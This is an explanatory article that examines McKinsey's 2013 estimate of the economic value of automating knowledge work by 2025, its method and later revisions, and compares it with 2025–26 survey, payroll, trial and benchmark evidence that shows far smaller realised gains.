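# McKinsey's 2013 forecast of the economic impact of automating knowledge work by 2025

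## What did McKinsey forecast in 2013, and what do its figures mean?

In May 2013 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, published a study funded by the firm's partners. *Disruptive technologies* estimated what twelve technologies could be worth to the world each year by 2025. One of them was the automation of knowledge work, meaning the use of computers for tasks that rely on complex analysis, subtle judgment and creative problem solving. The institute estimated that this could be worth $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year in 2025, compared with $1.7 trillion to $4.5 trillion for advanced robotics and $0.2 trillion to $1.9 trillion for autonomous vehicles.

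Six people at McKinsey wrote the study: James Manyika, Michael Chui, Jacques Bughin, Richard Dobbs, Peter Bisson and Alex Marrs. The economists Hal Varian of Google, Erik Brynjolfsson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Martin Baily of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, advised them. Brynjolfsson and his MIT colleague Andrew McAfee had predicted in a 2011 book that many knowledge workers would have a hard time, according to The Economist's *The age of smart machines* (2013).

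### How the institute chose the twelve

Manyika and colleagues began with more than 100 candidate technologies, gathered from academic journals, the business and technology press, venture-capital portfolios and interviews with experts. They kept those that met four criteria. The technology had to be advancing rapidly or going through a breakthrough, and its effects had to reach broadly across industries, products or people. A large amount of economic value had to be at stake, and the effect had to be potentially disruptive, meaning it could change how people live and work or which firms and countries prosper.

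The table gives the range for each technology. The last column divides the high estimate by the low one.

| Technology | Potential economic impact in 2025, $ trillion a year | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile internet | 3.7–10.8 | 2.9 |
| Automation of knowledge work | 5.2–6.7 | 1.3 |
| Internet of Things (sensors and software in physical objects) | 2.7–6.2 | 2.3 |
| Cloud technology | 1.7–6.2 | 3.6 |
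| Advanced robotics | 1.7–4.5 | 2.6 |
| Autonomous and near-autonomous vehicles | 0.2–1.9 | 9.5 |
| Next-generation genomics | 0.7–1.6 | 2.3 |
| Energy storage | 0.1–0.6 | 6.0 |
| 3D printing | 0.2–0.6 | 3.0 |
| Advanced materials | 0.2–0.5 | 2.5 |
| Advanced oil and gas exploration and recovery | 0.1–0.5 | 5.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.2–0.3 | 1.5 |
| All twelve, after overlaps | 14–33 | 2.4 |

The rows add up to $16.7–40.4 trillion, well above the combined figure in the last line, because some applications belong to more than one row. For instance, a phone app that runs on remote servers could count under both mobile internet and cloud technology.

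Neither artificial intelligence nor "Big Data", the subject of an institute report two years earlier, has its own row. In a New York Times story that ran in India as Business Standard's *The $33-trn tech payoff*, Chui said Big Data was not listed separately because tools for finding patterns in very large bodies of data had become a foundation for several of the twelve technologies, including knowledge work, robotics, genomics and the Internet of Things. MIT Technology Review's *Other People’s Breakthrough Technologies* called the study well done but noted that it dealt in overall trends, while the magazine's own yearly list picked specific technologies. That breadth matters when checking the forecast, because "automation of knowledge work" names a result rather than a particular technique, and the estimate could come true using methods that nobody at McKinsey had in mind in 2013.

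Of the twelve technologies in the table, knowledge work automation has the highest low estimate, $1.5 trillion above the one for mobile internet. It also has the narrowest range in proportion. Its high estimate is only 1.3 times its low one, compared with 9.5 times for vehicles (a rough ratio, since the low estimate for vehicles, $0.2 trillion, is rounded and could be anything from $0.15 to $0.25 trillion). As a result, knowledge work makes up about 31 percent of the sum of the low estimates and about 17 percent of the sum of the high ones.

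McKinsey's ranges show only how far it varied its assumptions, so the narrow range for automating knowledge work is not a statistical margin of error. Some of the other ranges were wide for an obvious reason. The value of new ways to extract oil, for example, depends on the price of oil, which Business Standard noted had moved between roughly $23 and $146 over the previous decade. Software that exercises judgment was a much less settled business in 2013 than drilling, so it is surprising that its range was the narrowest.

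### How the institute calculated the figures

The calculation followed the same general pattern for each technology. Manyika and colleagues first chose a set of applications that they thought would account for much of the value by 2025. For each one they worked out what the technology would act on, usually a body of spending or wages, and projected its size forward to 2025. They then assumed that a certain share of it would adopt the technology, and that each adopter would gain a certain amount in productivity or in some other value. In simplified form:

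potential economic impact = affected base in 2025 × adoption rate × gain from adoption

In an invented example, if companies will spend $1 trillion on some activity in 2025, 40 percent of that spending moves to a new technology, and the technology cuts the cost of that portion by a quarter, the potential economic impact is $100 billion a year. The terms multiply, so errors in them compound. If adoption and savings are each half the assumed level, the result is $25 billion, a quarter of the estimate. The study gives a range because McKinsey ran the calculation with lower and higher assumptions.

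McKinsey measured impact against a base case for 2025 in which the economy had grown but the technology had neither improved nor spread since 2013. For example, more than 1.1 billion people already owned smartphones and tablets in 2013, by The Economist's count. The impact includes new users and new abilities, but not what those devices could already do for their owners.

No one can observe a 2025 in which a technology stayed frozen. Anyone who later estimates how much the technology added must reconstruct that 2025, and two careful people may reconstruct it differently.

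McKinsey counted consumer surplus as well as savings for companies. Consumer surplus is the difference between what users would have been willing to pay for something and what they paid. McKinsey used it to include time saved, a cleaner environment and better health, and valued one year of life in full health, known as a quality-adjusted life year, at up to $100,000. This surplus can be a large share of a technology's gains; McKinsey estimated that consumers had captured two-thirds of the gains from the internet up to then, according to The Economist.

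### Potential and realised value

McKinsey cautions that its figures measure potential economic impact, meaning the value a technology could create in 2025 if people overcame the barriers that can be overcome. The figures are not revenue or gross domestic product (GDP), and they cannot be converted into either because they include consumer surplus. They cover only the applications that McKinsey chose to size. McKinsey did not work out who would gain at whose expense, since that would depend on competition and business models. It also did not fully adjust the estimates for risk or probability. An expected value would halve the figure for a technology with an even chance of failing outright, but these figures include no such reduction, so even the low end of a range assumes that the technology broadly works.

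McKinsey left out whole applications, so its estimates are too low as a measure of everything a technology might do. It also left out the chance of failure, which makes them too high as a guide to what to expect. There is no reason to think the two errors cancel.

"We're not in the prediction business, and we're not in the forecasting business," Chui told the New York Times. A later reader can therefore compare McKinsey's figures with either the realised value, meaning what the technology actually produced in 2025, or the potential value, meaning what the technology of 2025 could have produced if people had put it to use. A program that drafts sound contracts but that hardly any law firm has bought has little realised value but may have high potential value.

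The study's own definition falls somewhere between the two, which makes it awkward to apply. In setting adoption rates, McKinsey allowed for investment cycles (the years that companies take to replace equipment and systems) and the time it takes to build infrastructure, but not for cultural or political resistance. A capability that was ready in 2016 would therefore still count even if a profession or a legislature kept it out. One that first appeared late in 2025 would come too late to count for its full sum, even though the technology could do the work by then.

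The causes of slow adoption are hard to separate. A hospital that does not buy a diagnostic system may be waiting for its old one to wear out, which the estimate should already include, or its doctors may distrust the new one, which the estimate leaves out. Often both will be true. For almost any shortfall, defenders of the forecast can therefore blame resistance, while critics can blame overly generous assumptions about investment.

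Realised value is not simple to measure either. National accounts record what people pay but not what they would have been willing to pay, and estimates of the difference, called consumer surplus, depend on what is counted. According to Business Standard's story, Google's economists valued the time that people save by searching the web at up to $65 billion a year. Four months later, *The disruptive dozen* (Brynjolfsson, Manyika and McAfee, 2013) put the annual value of online search at $1 trillion. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the second includes more than saved time, but a forecast made up partly of consumer surplus also depends on what is counted.

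### How readers took the figures

The headline on the New York Times story in India left out most of the warnings. It gave only the top of the combined range, $33 trillion, and called it a "payoff". But the story itself gave the full range, explained consumer surplus, and compared the $33 trillion with the roughly $100 trillion that economists then expected the world to produce in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the $33 trillion includes consumer surplus, which measures of economic output don't count.

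Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who included one of the study's authors and one of its advisers, also stated the potential impact as a fact about the future. Their September article said that the combined annual impact of the twelve technologies "will reach $14-33 trillion by 2025", and only later reminded executives that the economic potential was "exactly that – potential". The same article, with both phrases, is on the McKinsey Global Institute's website as *Are you ready for the second machine age?*.

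Readers also used the table to rank the technologies, although the institute had written that the relative sizes did not constitute a "ranking", since it had not sized every application. The trade press ran headlines such as TechTarget's *McKinsey declares mobile Internet the most disruptive technology*. Mobile internet has the largest high estimate, but knowledge work has the largest low estimate.

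The Economist's columnist treated the study as a report on office work and left out its totals. The columnist argued that knowledge workers were now in the same position as stocking-weavers in the time of the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century. According to the columnist, the institute put a "typically positive spin" on this by arguing that people relieved of undemanding tasks would move on to more complex ones, but it also worried about wider inequality, social exclusion and a backlash.

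Economists were then arguing over whether new technology would do much for growth. Baily, who was an adviser to the study and so not a neutral judge, said it supported the view that there was a lot of innovation with significant effects. The best-known pessimist, Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, forecast in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) that American output per hour would rise by 1.3 percent a year over the following four decades, compared with 2.36 percent between 1891 and 1972. He assumed that innovation would continue at its recent pace, so he started from the average since 1972, 1.59 percent, and subtracted a little for slower progress in education.

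Gordon's view of the office was close to the opposite of McKinsey's. He argued that computers had transformed the office between 1970 and 2005 but that progress had then stopped, so that office workers' equipment and productivity closely resembled those of a decade earlier. He complained that "the techno-optimists do not provide time horizons or specific numbers". McKinsey's study did give a date and a range for every technology, though it is open to many other objections. Its figures don't settle the disagreement, because Gordon was forecasting measured output in one country, while McKinsey was estimating potential across the world, including consumer surplus. An hour that a better search tool saves somebody at home counts towards McKinsey's total but not Gordon's, so users could gain a lot even if measured growth were slow.

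The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that by 2025 software could take on knowledge tasks equal to the output of 110 million to 140 million full-time equivalents (FTEs), an FTE being the work one full-time employee does in a year. By September 2013, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), an Oxford paper best known for its estimate that 47 percent of American employment was at risk from computers, had cited the institute for the claim that algorithms could substitute for "approximately 140 million full-time knowledge workers worldwide". This version leaves out the lower figure and the 2025 date, and it changes the unit from FTEs to workers. If software takes over a fifth of the work of each of five people, it has done one FTE of work, but all five may still have their jobs.

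Frey and Osborne knew the difference, because a few lines later they wrote that many of the affected occupations were still far from fully computerisable and that automating some tasks would simply free people to do others. Their 47 percent comes from their own scoring of 702 occupations, so it does not depend on McKinsey's figure. But a reader who took the 140 million from their paper would have got the top of McKinsey's range, described as the number of workers machines could replace.

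## How did McKinsey arrive at $5.2–6.7 trillion, and how has it revised the estimate?

Manyika and colleagues reached McKinsey's figure by projecting what employers would spend on knowledge workers in 2025, assuming that software could do part of the work, and valuing that part at roughly what it would have cost to employ people to do it. Their data covered 11 countries and 20 occupations, which they sorted into five groups.

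| Group | Workers in 2025, million | Employment cost, $ trillion | Work that software could do, million FTEs | Value per FTE, $ | Potential economic impact, $ trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common business functions (clerical work, customer service, sales) | 125 | 4.4 | 50–65 | 35,000 | 1.7–2.2 |
| Social sector services (education, health care) | 55 | 2.8 | 20–30 | 50,000 | 1.1–1.4 |
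| Technical professions (science, engineering, IT) | 35 | 2.2 | 15 | 60,000 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Management | 50 | 2.9 | 15–20 | 60,000 | 0.8–1.1 |
| Professional services (finance, law) | 25 | 1.5 | 10 | 65,000 | 0.6–0.8 |
| All five | 290 | 13.8 | 110–140 | about 48,000 | 5.2–6.7 |

In the top row, McKinsey expected employers to spend $4.4 trillion on 125 million clerical, customer service and sales workers, or about $35,000 each. It assumed software could do the work of 50 million to 65 million of them. Multiplying by $35,000 gives $1.75 trillion to $2.28 trillion, which differs from the study's $1.7–2.2 trillion because of rounding. Rounding has a larger effect in the technical professions, where 15 million full-time equivalents at $60,000 each come to $0.9 trillion, slightly below the study's range.

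In every group the value per FTE is close to the average employment cost, so the whole estimate depends on McKinsey's assumption that software could do 38–48 percent of knowledge workers' work by 2025. That is equal to the work of 110–140 million people out of 290 million, and $5.2–6.7 trillion is almost exactly the same share of $13.8 trillion. By value, the share is lowest for managers, at about 28–38 percent, and highest for the technical professions, at about 45–55 percent. The calculation doesn't visibly include consumer surplus, which makes this estimate easier to check than most of the other eleven.

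Clerical work makes up $1.1–1.3 trillion of the total, more than law and health care combined ($0.5–0.7 trillion). An article on the McKinsey Global Institute's website misleadingly connected the estimate with "highly skilled knowledge-based jobs in fields like law and medicine".

### What the inputs rest on

In 2013 McKinsey counted more than 230 million knowledge workers, who cost their employers more than $9 trillion a year. It projected that this cost would be about 50 percent higher in 2025. If the two figures cover the same occupations, the number of workers rises by about 26 percent and the annual cost of each by about 22 percent, from $39,000 to $48,000. This growth is part of the base case, in which employers keep hiring people. The same shares of the 2013 wage bill would be worth $3.4–4.3 trillion, so about a third of the $5.2–6.7 trillion comes from payroll growth, which does not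 depend on how good the software is.

The assumed share is harder to defend, because the evidence available in 2013 was thin. Manyika and colleagues pointed to Watson, the IBM system that had beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and that cancer specialists in New York were beginning to use. They also pointed to Apple's voice assistant Siri, software that handled customers' calls, and software that searched documents before a trial. Frey and Osborne, who discussed the same kinds of product, reported that one supplier's call automation was meant to cost 60 to 80 percent less than an outsourced call centre, and that one legal search system had sorted more than 570,000 documents in two days.

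These results are impressive for single activities, but they don't show how much of an occupation's time each activity takes or how many employers will buy the product. Suppose, for illustration, that reading documents takes a fifth of a lawyer's time, software removes three-quarters of that, and half of all firms adopt it. The software would then do 7.5 percent of the profession's work. McKinsey's figure for professional services was at least 40 percent. If only half of firms adopted the software, it would have to do 80 percent of the work in those firms to reach that level.

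McKinsey was forecasting twelve years ahead and reasonably expected the products to improve, and they did. But a quiz-show victory is no basis for choosing between a share of 10 percent and one of 40 percent for 2025.

The range is nevertheless so narrow because McKinsey varied only the amount of automatable work, as the table of the five groups shows. The high estimate of that work is just 1.27 times the low one. For each group, McKinsey used a single projection of the wage bill and a single value per FTE. If McKinsey had assumed in the low case that software would do 20 percent of the work, and had left the high case unchanged, the range would have been $2.8–6.7 trillion. The high figure would then have been 2.4 times the low one, the same ratio as for the twelve technologies together.

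The next table keeps McKinsey's wage bill and changes only the share of work that software does.

| Share of knowledge work done by software | Million FTEs | Potential economic impact, $ trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 29 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 58 | 2.8 |
| 38% (McKinsey's low case) | 110 | 5.2 |
| 48% (McKinsey's high case) | 140 | 6.7 |

At 10 percent, the low estimate for knowledge work would drop from the highest of the twelve technologies to below those for cloud technology and advanced robotics. The mix of workers also matters, though less. The 10 percent would be worth about $1.0 trillion if it all fell on clerical, customer service and sales staff, and about $1.8 trillion if it all fell on technical and professional staff.

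Another way to test the assumption is to convert it to an annual growth rate. If software does 38–48 percent of the work and people spend the time they gain on something equally valuable, output per knowledge worker rises by 38–48 percent. Over twelve years, that is 2.7–3.3 percent a year, on top of any growth already in the base case. This is about twice the 1.59 percent a year that Gordon measured for American output per hour since 1972. His figure covers the whole economy, and one kind of work can improve faster than the average, but McKinsey's estimate required knowledge work to start improving at that pace almost immediately.

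Some of what McKinsey left out would raise the figure. It did not count improvements in the quality of work, such as more accurate diagnoses, or discoveries that people would not have made without the software. In science and medicine these could be worth more than the hours saved, since finding a drug five years sooner is worth far more than the researchers' salaries.

Other omissions tend to make the estimate too high. McKinsey does not subtract the cost of building and running the software. It also values every automated hour at the going wage, although adding labour equal to that of 110–140 million workers would probably lower the price of such work. The calculation leaves out the new demand that cheaper analysis might create, as cheaper computing did, which would soften the fall in price.

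### The later estimates

McKinsey returned to the subject several times. *A future that works* (2017) divided some 800 occupations into about 2,000 activities and assessed which of them existing technology could perform. *The economic potential of generative AI* (June 2023) covered software that produces text, images and computer code. The most recent of these studies, *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), uses "agents" for machines that do nonphysical work and "robots" for machines that do physical work. Jeffrey Funk's *AI and Economic Productivity* (2019), a critical article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quotes a further estimate from 2018.

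| Estimate | Figure | What it measures | Date attached | Comparable with 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manyika and colleagues, 2013 | $5.2–6.7 trillion a year | Employment cost of the knowledge work that software could do, worldwide | 2025 | – |
| *A future that works*, 2017 | Almost $16 trillion | Yearly wages for all activities that existing technology could do, worldwide, including physical work | None for the wages; half of work activities automated by about 2055 | No |
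| McKinsey in 2018, quoted by Funk | $3.5–5.8 trillion a year | Value of AI techniques in nine business functions across 19 industries | None | No |
| McKinsey, 2023 | $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | Value of 63 uses of generative AI, worldwide | None | No |
| Yee and colleagues, 2025 | $2.9 trillion a year | Wages for the hours automated in a middle scenario, United States, including physical work | 2030 | Same kind of sum, different coverage |

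McKinsey's figures measure such different things that the apparent rise in 2017 and the repeated cuts after it can't be read as revisions of a single estimate. The 2023 figure covers only generative AI and is additional to the value of other AI. According to McKinsey, it would increase the impact of all artificial intelligence by 15 to 40 percent, which implies that the institute already valued other AI at something like $11–17 trillion a year. McKinsey also says the estimate would roughly double if it included generative AI built into software that people use for other tasks. Doubling gives $5.2–8.8 trillion, which overlaps the 2013 range but doesn't confirm it, because the 2023 study started from individual uses in business and attached no year to the total.

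The important change came in 2017, when McKinsey began to estimate separately what technology could do and how quickly it would be adopted. Its 2013 forecast had combined the two in a single number for 2025. In 2017 the institute estimated that existing technology could automate about half of all paid working time, a share it called technical automation potential. But it expected half of 2017's work activities to be automated only around 2055, give or take twenty years. In 2023 it moved the midpoint of that range ten years earlier, to 2045. Both dates refer to all work, including cooking and construction, so they do not strictly contradict a figure of 38–48 percent of knowledge work by 2025. They do suggest that McKinsey had become much less confident about the speed of adoption.

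The 2025 study gives the best comparison because its method is nearly the same as in 2013. For each occupation, Yee and colleagues multiplied employment by wages and by the share of work they expected employers to automate by 2030. They used wages and salaries from 2024, whereas the 2013 study also counted benefits and projected future growth. American employers had about 154 million jobs in 2024 at average pay of about $68,000, for a total of roughly $10.5 trillion. The $2.9 trillion is about 28 percent of that total. In McKinsey's middle scenario for 2030 in the United States, one of the richest countries, machines do a smaller share of work than they did in its 2013 low case for knowledge workers worldwide by 2025. The gap would be smaller for office work alone, because physical work lowers the 2030 average.

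McKinsey's later estimate of what the technology could do, however, implies that it did not overestimate the machines of 2025 in its 2013 study. Yee and colleagues found that existing technologies, including some that had only worked in a laboratory, could in theory automate activities that take up 57 percent of American working hours, with agents accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. That is the more cautious of two scenarios; the other gives 65 percent. Nonphysical work makes up 65 percent of all hours, so agents could do about two-thirds of it, well above the 38–48 percent that McKinsey assumed for knowledge work in 2013. The two categories are not identical, because nonphysical work includes much that McKinsey would not have called knowledge work in 2013.

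These percentages depend on experts comparing machines' abilities with the skill each activity requires. That is a better method than reasoning from a few products, but it gives little indication of whether a system is reliable or cheap enough for an employer to use. Yee and colleagues warn that adoption may take decades. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud, although it had been widely available since the mid-2000s. Most of this history was available in 2013, and an estimate that accounted for it would have needed a low case well under 38 percent.

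Yee and colleagues also interpret their dollar figure more carefully. They describe the $2.9 trillion as resources that automation could release for other uses, and leave open what would happen to GDP, productivity and employment. The same caution applies to the 2013 figure, because an hour that software saves is worth an hour's wage only if somebody does something useful with it. Fortune (2025) passed the later warnings on to its readers, explaining that the 57 percent measured technical potential in tasks and not the inevitable loss of jobs, a distinction often missed in 2013.

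### Funk's criticism

Funk, a technology consultant and former professor who wrote his doctoral thesis on the economics of robots and AI in the early 1980s, thought such forecasts began from bad evidence. He was writing about the 2017 and 2018 reports and did not mention the 2013 one. He argued that many of McKinsey's estimates extrapolated start-ups' claims to whole industries. His main example was a predicted 10 percent improvement in energy efficiency, which he said relied on the reported successes of Nest, a maker of smart thermostats, and the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind had said in 2016 that its software cut the cooling bill at a Google data centre by 40 percent. Three years later, Funk could find no evidence of important gains at other data centres, and DeepMind's talks with the operator of Britain's electricity grid had broken down.

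Funk then looked at 40 American AI start-ups that were worth more than $1 billion or had raised more than $70 million. Seventeen made basic computing hardware and software, including security products. Eight sold software to automate tasks, but three of these worked on sales and marketing, where a company with better software mostly takes customers from its rivals. He counted only four whose products might raise productivity much. Three of the 40 worked in health care, and he wondered whether Watson's disappointing record in medicine had something to do with the small number. He concluded that none of the 40 was likely to boost the American economy much in the following decade.

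The best reply is that start-ups are a poor place to look. Large companies build a lot of software for themselves or buy it from established suppliers, and a list of young firms includes neither. A start-up's losses also don't show that its product is useless, since customers may be getting more than they pay for. Funk acknowledged that Amazon took seven years to make a profit. His list also included OpenAI, which released ChatGPT three years after he took its vague mission as a sign that useful products were many years away.

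That answers his count of companies better than his complaint about method. The 2013 study did what he objected to on a larger scale, putting suppliers' results on narrow tasks alongside an assumption about the work of 290 million people. His point about sales software weakens the study less, because the 2013 calculation counted the time of sales staff and not the customers they might win.

Like McKinsey, Funk thought software for white-collar work was the most promising use of AI, but he expected it to spread gradually, as spreadsheets and computer-aided design had, and to produce large gains only over decades. By then, McKinsey had moved its own dates much closer to his.

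## How much knowledge work had AI taken over by 2025?

The best survey evidence suggests that generative AI took over roughly 2 to 4 percent of knowledge work in the United States in 2025. To reach McKinsey's low estimate, software would have had to do 38 percent of knowledge work worldwide. McKinsey expected employers to spend $13.8 trillion a year on knowledge workers. If the whole world had used AI as Americans did, the value would have been about $0.25–0.5 trillion a year, compared with the $5.2–6.7 trillion McKinsey estimated.

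### Hours, pay and productivity

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. People who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Everyone else counts as saving nothing. FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, publishes the results as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Across all workers, including cooks and builders, the saving was 1.6–2.0 percent of working hours in 2025. Other FRED series cover occupations closer to McKinsey's groups. The value column shows what each 2025 average would be worth if it applied to all the knowledge work in McKinsey's estimate.

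| American workers | Hours saved, 2025 average | Hours saved, second quarter of 2026 | Value at the 2025 rate, $ trillion a year | McKinsey's assumption for the nearest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.25 | 38–48% (all knowledge work) |
| Computing and mathematics | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.51 | 45–55% |
| Management | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.40 | 28–38% |
| Business and finance | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.31 | at least 40% |

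To match McKinsey's low estimate, an average knowledge worker with a 40-hour week would have needed about 15 more hours to do the same work without software. The survey could not record a saving that large accurately, because its top answer is "more than 4" hours. But even if a tenth of all workers chose that answer and really saved 15 hours, counting their full savings would add less than 3 percentage points to the total, so the cap can't explain the gap.

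The figures also rely on people's guesses about their own speed and leave out improvements in quality, although McKinsey left those out too. They cover only generative AI, whereas McKinsey's total included other software improvements since 2013, such as better document search, fraud detection and call routing. No one has a good estimate of those gains. On the other hand, poorer countries probably use AI less at work than the United States does, so the American rates are probably too high for the world as a whole. Even if the true figure were five times the highest one in the table, it would be about half of McKinsey's low estimate.

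Low use explains much of the shortfall. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those they used AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". Four out of five occupations had adoption rates above 20 percent, but no task had more than 70 percent of the people who perform it using AI. Clerical workers, whose work accounted for $1.1–1.3 trillion of McKinsey's total, used AI less than researchers had predicted from the content of their jobs, possibly because of limited technical skills or rules about private data.

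In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations that suit AI chatbots, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official monthly payroll records, which don't depend on workers' guesses, and compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found no average effect on either and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day.

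AI may have done some work without changing pay, since an employer may keep the gain, and 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. AI itself had created some of those tasks, such as checking its output. But time savings fell well short of McKinsey's assumption even in the workplaces that did most to promote AI. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 19 percent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. McKinsey's low estimate required an average of about three hours a day.

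Denmark is a reasonable guide to other rich countries, since its workers took up chatbots about as fast as Americans and its employers can hire and fire easily. It is a weaker guide to India or Brazil. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, a year before McKinsey's date. In the United States, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose after ChatGPT's release in the occupations most exposed to large language models. But they compared whole occupations, and exposure is a poor predictor of adoption. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score.

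Official productivity figures capture the effects of every kind of software. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown at the same rate since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. If software for knowledge workers caused all of that acceleration, it would have raised output per hour by nearly 4 percent over six years. If knowledge work makes up half of all labour by value, its productivity would have risen by about 7 percent, worth about $1 trillion a year on the wage bill McKinsey used.

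That is generous, because many other things affect productivity and 2.1 percent is just the average since 1947. But it leaves out whatever new software contributed to ordinary growth before 2020. The figures also exclude government and non-profit organisations, which include most schools and many hospitals.

### What users gain and what AI companies earn

Hours saved at work leave out what people gain from using AI in their own time, and most of them pay nothing for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that benefit in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated that the average user in July 2025 would have wanted $98 to give up AI for a month. Multiplied by about 99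 million users and twelve months, this gives a consumer surplus of $116 billion a year. The same method gave $172 billion in March 2026, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion for July.

A minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the value. The median user in 2025 would have given up AI for a little over $3 a month, while 12 percent of those surveyed in 2026 refused even $500. The questions were hypothetical, and nobody had to give anything up. On the rough assumption that the world's surplus was four times the American figure, it came to less than $0.5 trillion in 2025. Adding all of it to the highest figure in the table of hours saved gives about $1 trillion, a fifth of McKinsey's low estimate. Even this total counts some benefits twice, because nearly half of the users surveyed in 2026 used AI for work.

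AI companies' revenue is a poor substitute for either measure. Users in Bick, Blandin and Deming's November 2024 survey saved an average of 5.4 percent of their work hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. At McKinsey's average value of about $23 an hour, this time is worth about $220 a month, while a typical subscription costs $20 and many people use a free version. Collis, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that American users gained $97 billion in 2024 from tools that earned about $7 billion in the United States. Revenue can also overstate the value, because companies pay for licences that their staff barely use.

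### Call centres, software and schools

McKinsey assumed that software could do 40–50 percent of the work in the group of jobs that includes customer service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company for *Generative AI at Work* (2025). The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, and some agents got it earlier than others, so the economists could compare them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. Beginners improved most, while the most experienced agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little. Even if every call centre had achieved the same gain, it would have been well under half of what McKinsey assumed.

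That early assistant helped people instead of replacing them. Systems that handle calls alone could save more, and one way to test this is to look at employment. Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 occupations, including customer support. Up to the end of 2024, Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut jobs or slowed hiring compared with other workplaces, and this held across the occupations.

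In software, productivity gains from AI were hard to find by 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Surveys that ask workers how many hours AI saves them may therefore be unreliable, although these programmers were unusually familiar with their code.

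In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers from the original trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. If the 18 percent estimate is right, those programmers produced about 22 percent more per hour with AI. That would be about half the gain McKinsey assumed for technical professions, and only for the part of their job spent programming.

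McKinsey assumed 40–50 percent for education and health care. Teachers were also in the Danish study, and chatbots had no significant effect on their pay or recorded hours. This result is weak evidence about schools, because a teacher who spends less time preparing lessons still has the same timetable.

AI has also given some teachers more to do. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 10 percent of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

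### What AI could have done in 2025

The forecast looks better as an estimate of potential. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and financial analysts. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compared the results without knowing which came from a machine, and judged the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6 percent of cases. By December, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for its new model GPT-5.2.

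These percentages overstate the working time saved, because someone has to check the output and redo the failures. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task, a success rate of 47.6 percent saves about 28 percent of the time, and one of 70.9 percent saves about 51 percent. By this estimate, AI passed McKinsey's 38 percent during the last months of 2025, but only for tasks that come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. If such tasks make up half of knowledge work, the overall saving is about 25 percent. It would reach 38 percent only if they made up three-quarters of knowledge work.

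AI did much worse on whole projects. For the *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, game design and data analysis. The best AI agent produced work that a client would have accepted for 2.5 percent of them. The projects took people almost 29 hours on average and often involved images or three-dimensional models, which were a weakness of AI at the time. McKinsey counted pieces of many people's jobs, not whole projects, so GDPval is a closer match to what it was estimating. But the freelance projects show how much of the work still depended on a person to put the pieces together.

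The best AI of December 2025 could probably do roughly a quarter to a half of knowledge work if people organised the work around it. This overlaps McKinsey's range, but it can't count in full because no company could have reorganised its work by the end of 2025 around a model released that month.

### Early or too large?

If McKinsey's forecast was mainly too early, the savings should keep growing until they approach its figures. The share of American working hours that AI saves grew by about a fifth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and has grown by about a third a year since late 2024. At those rates, it would reach 38 percent between 2036 and 2042.

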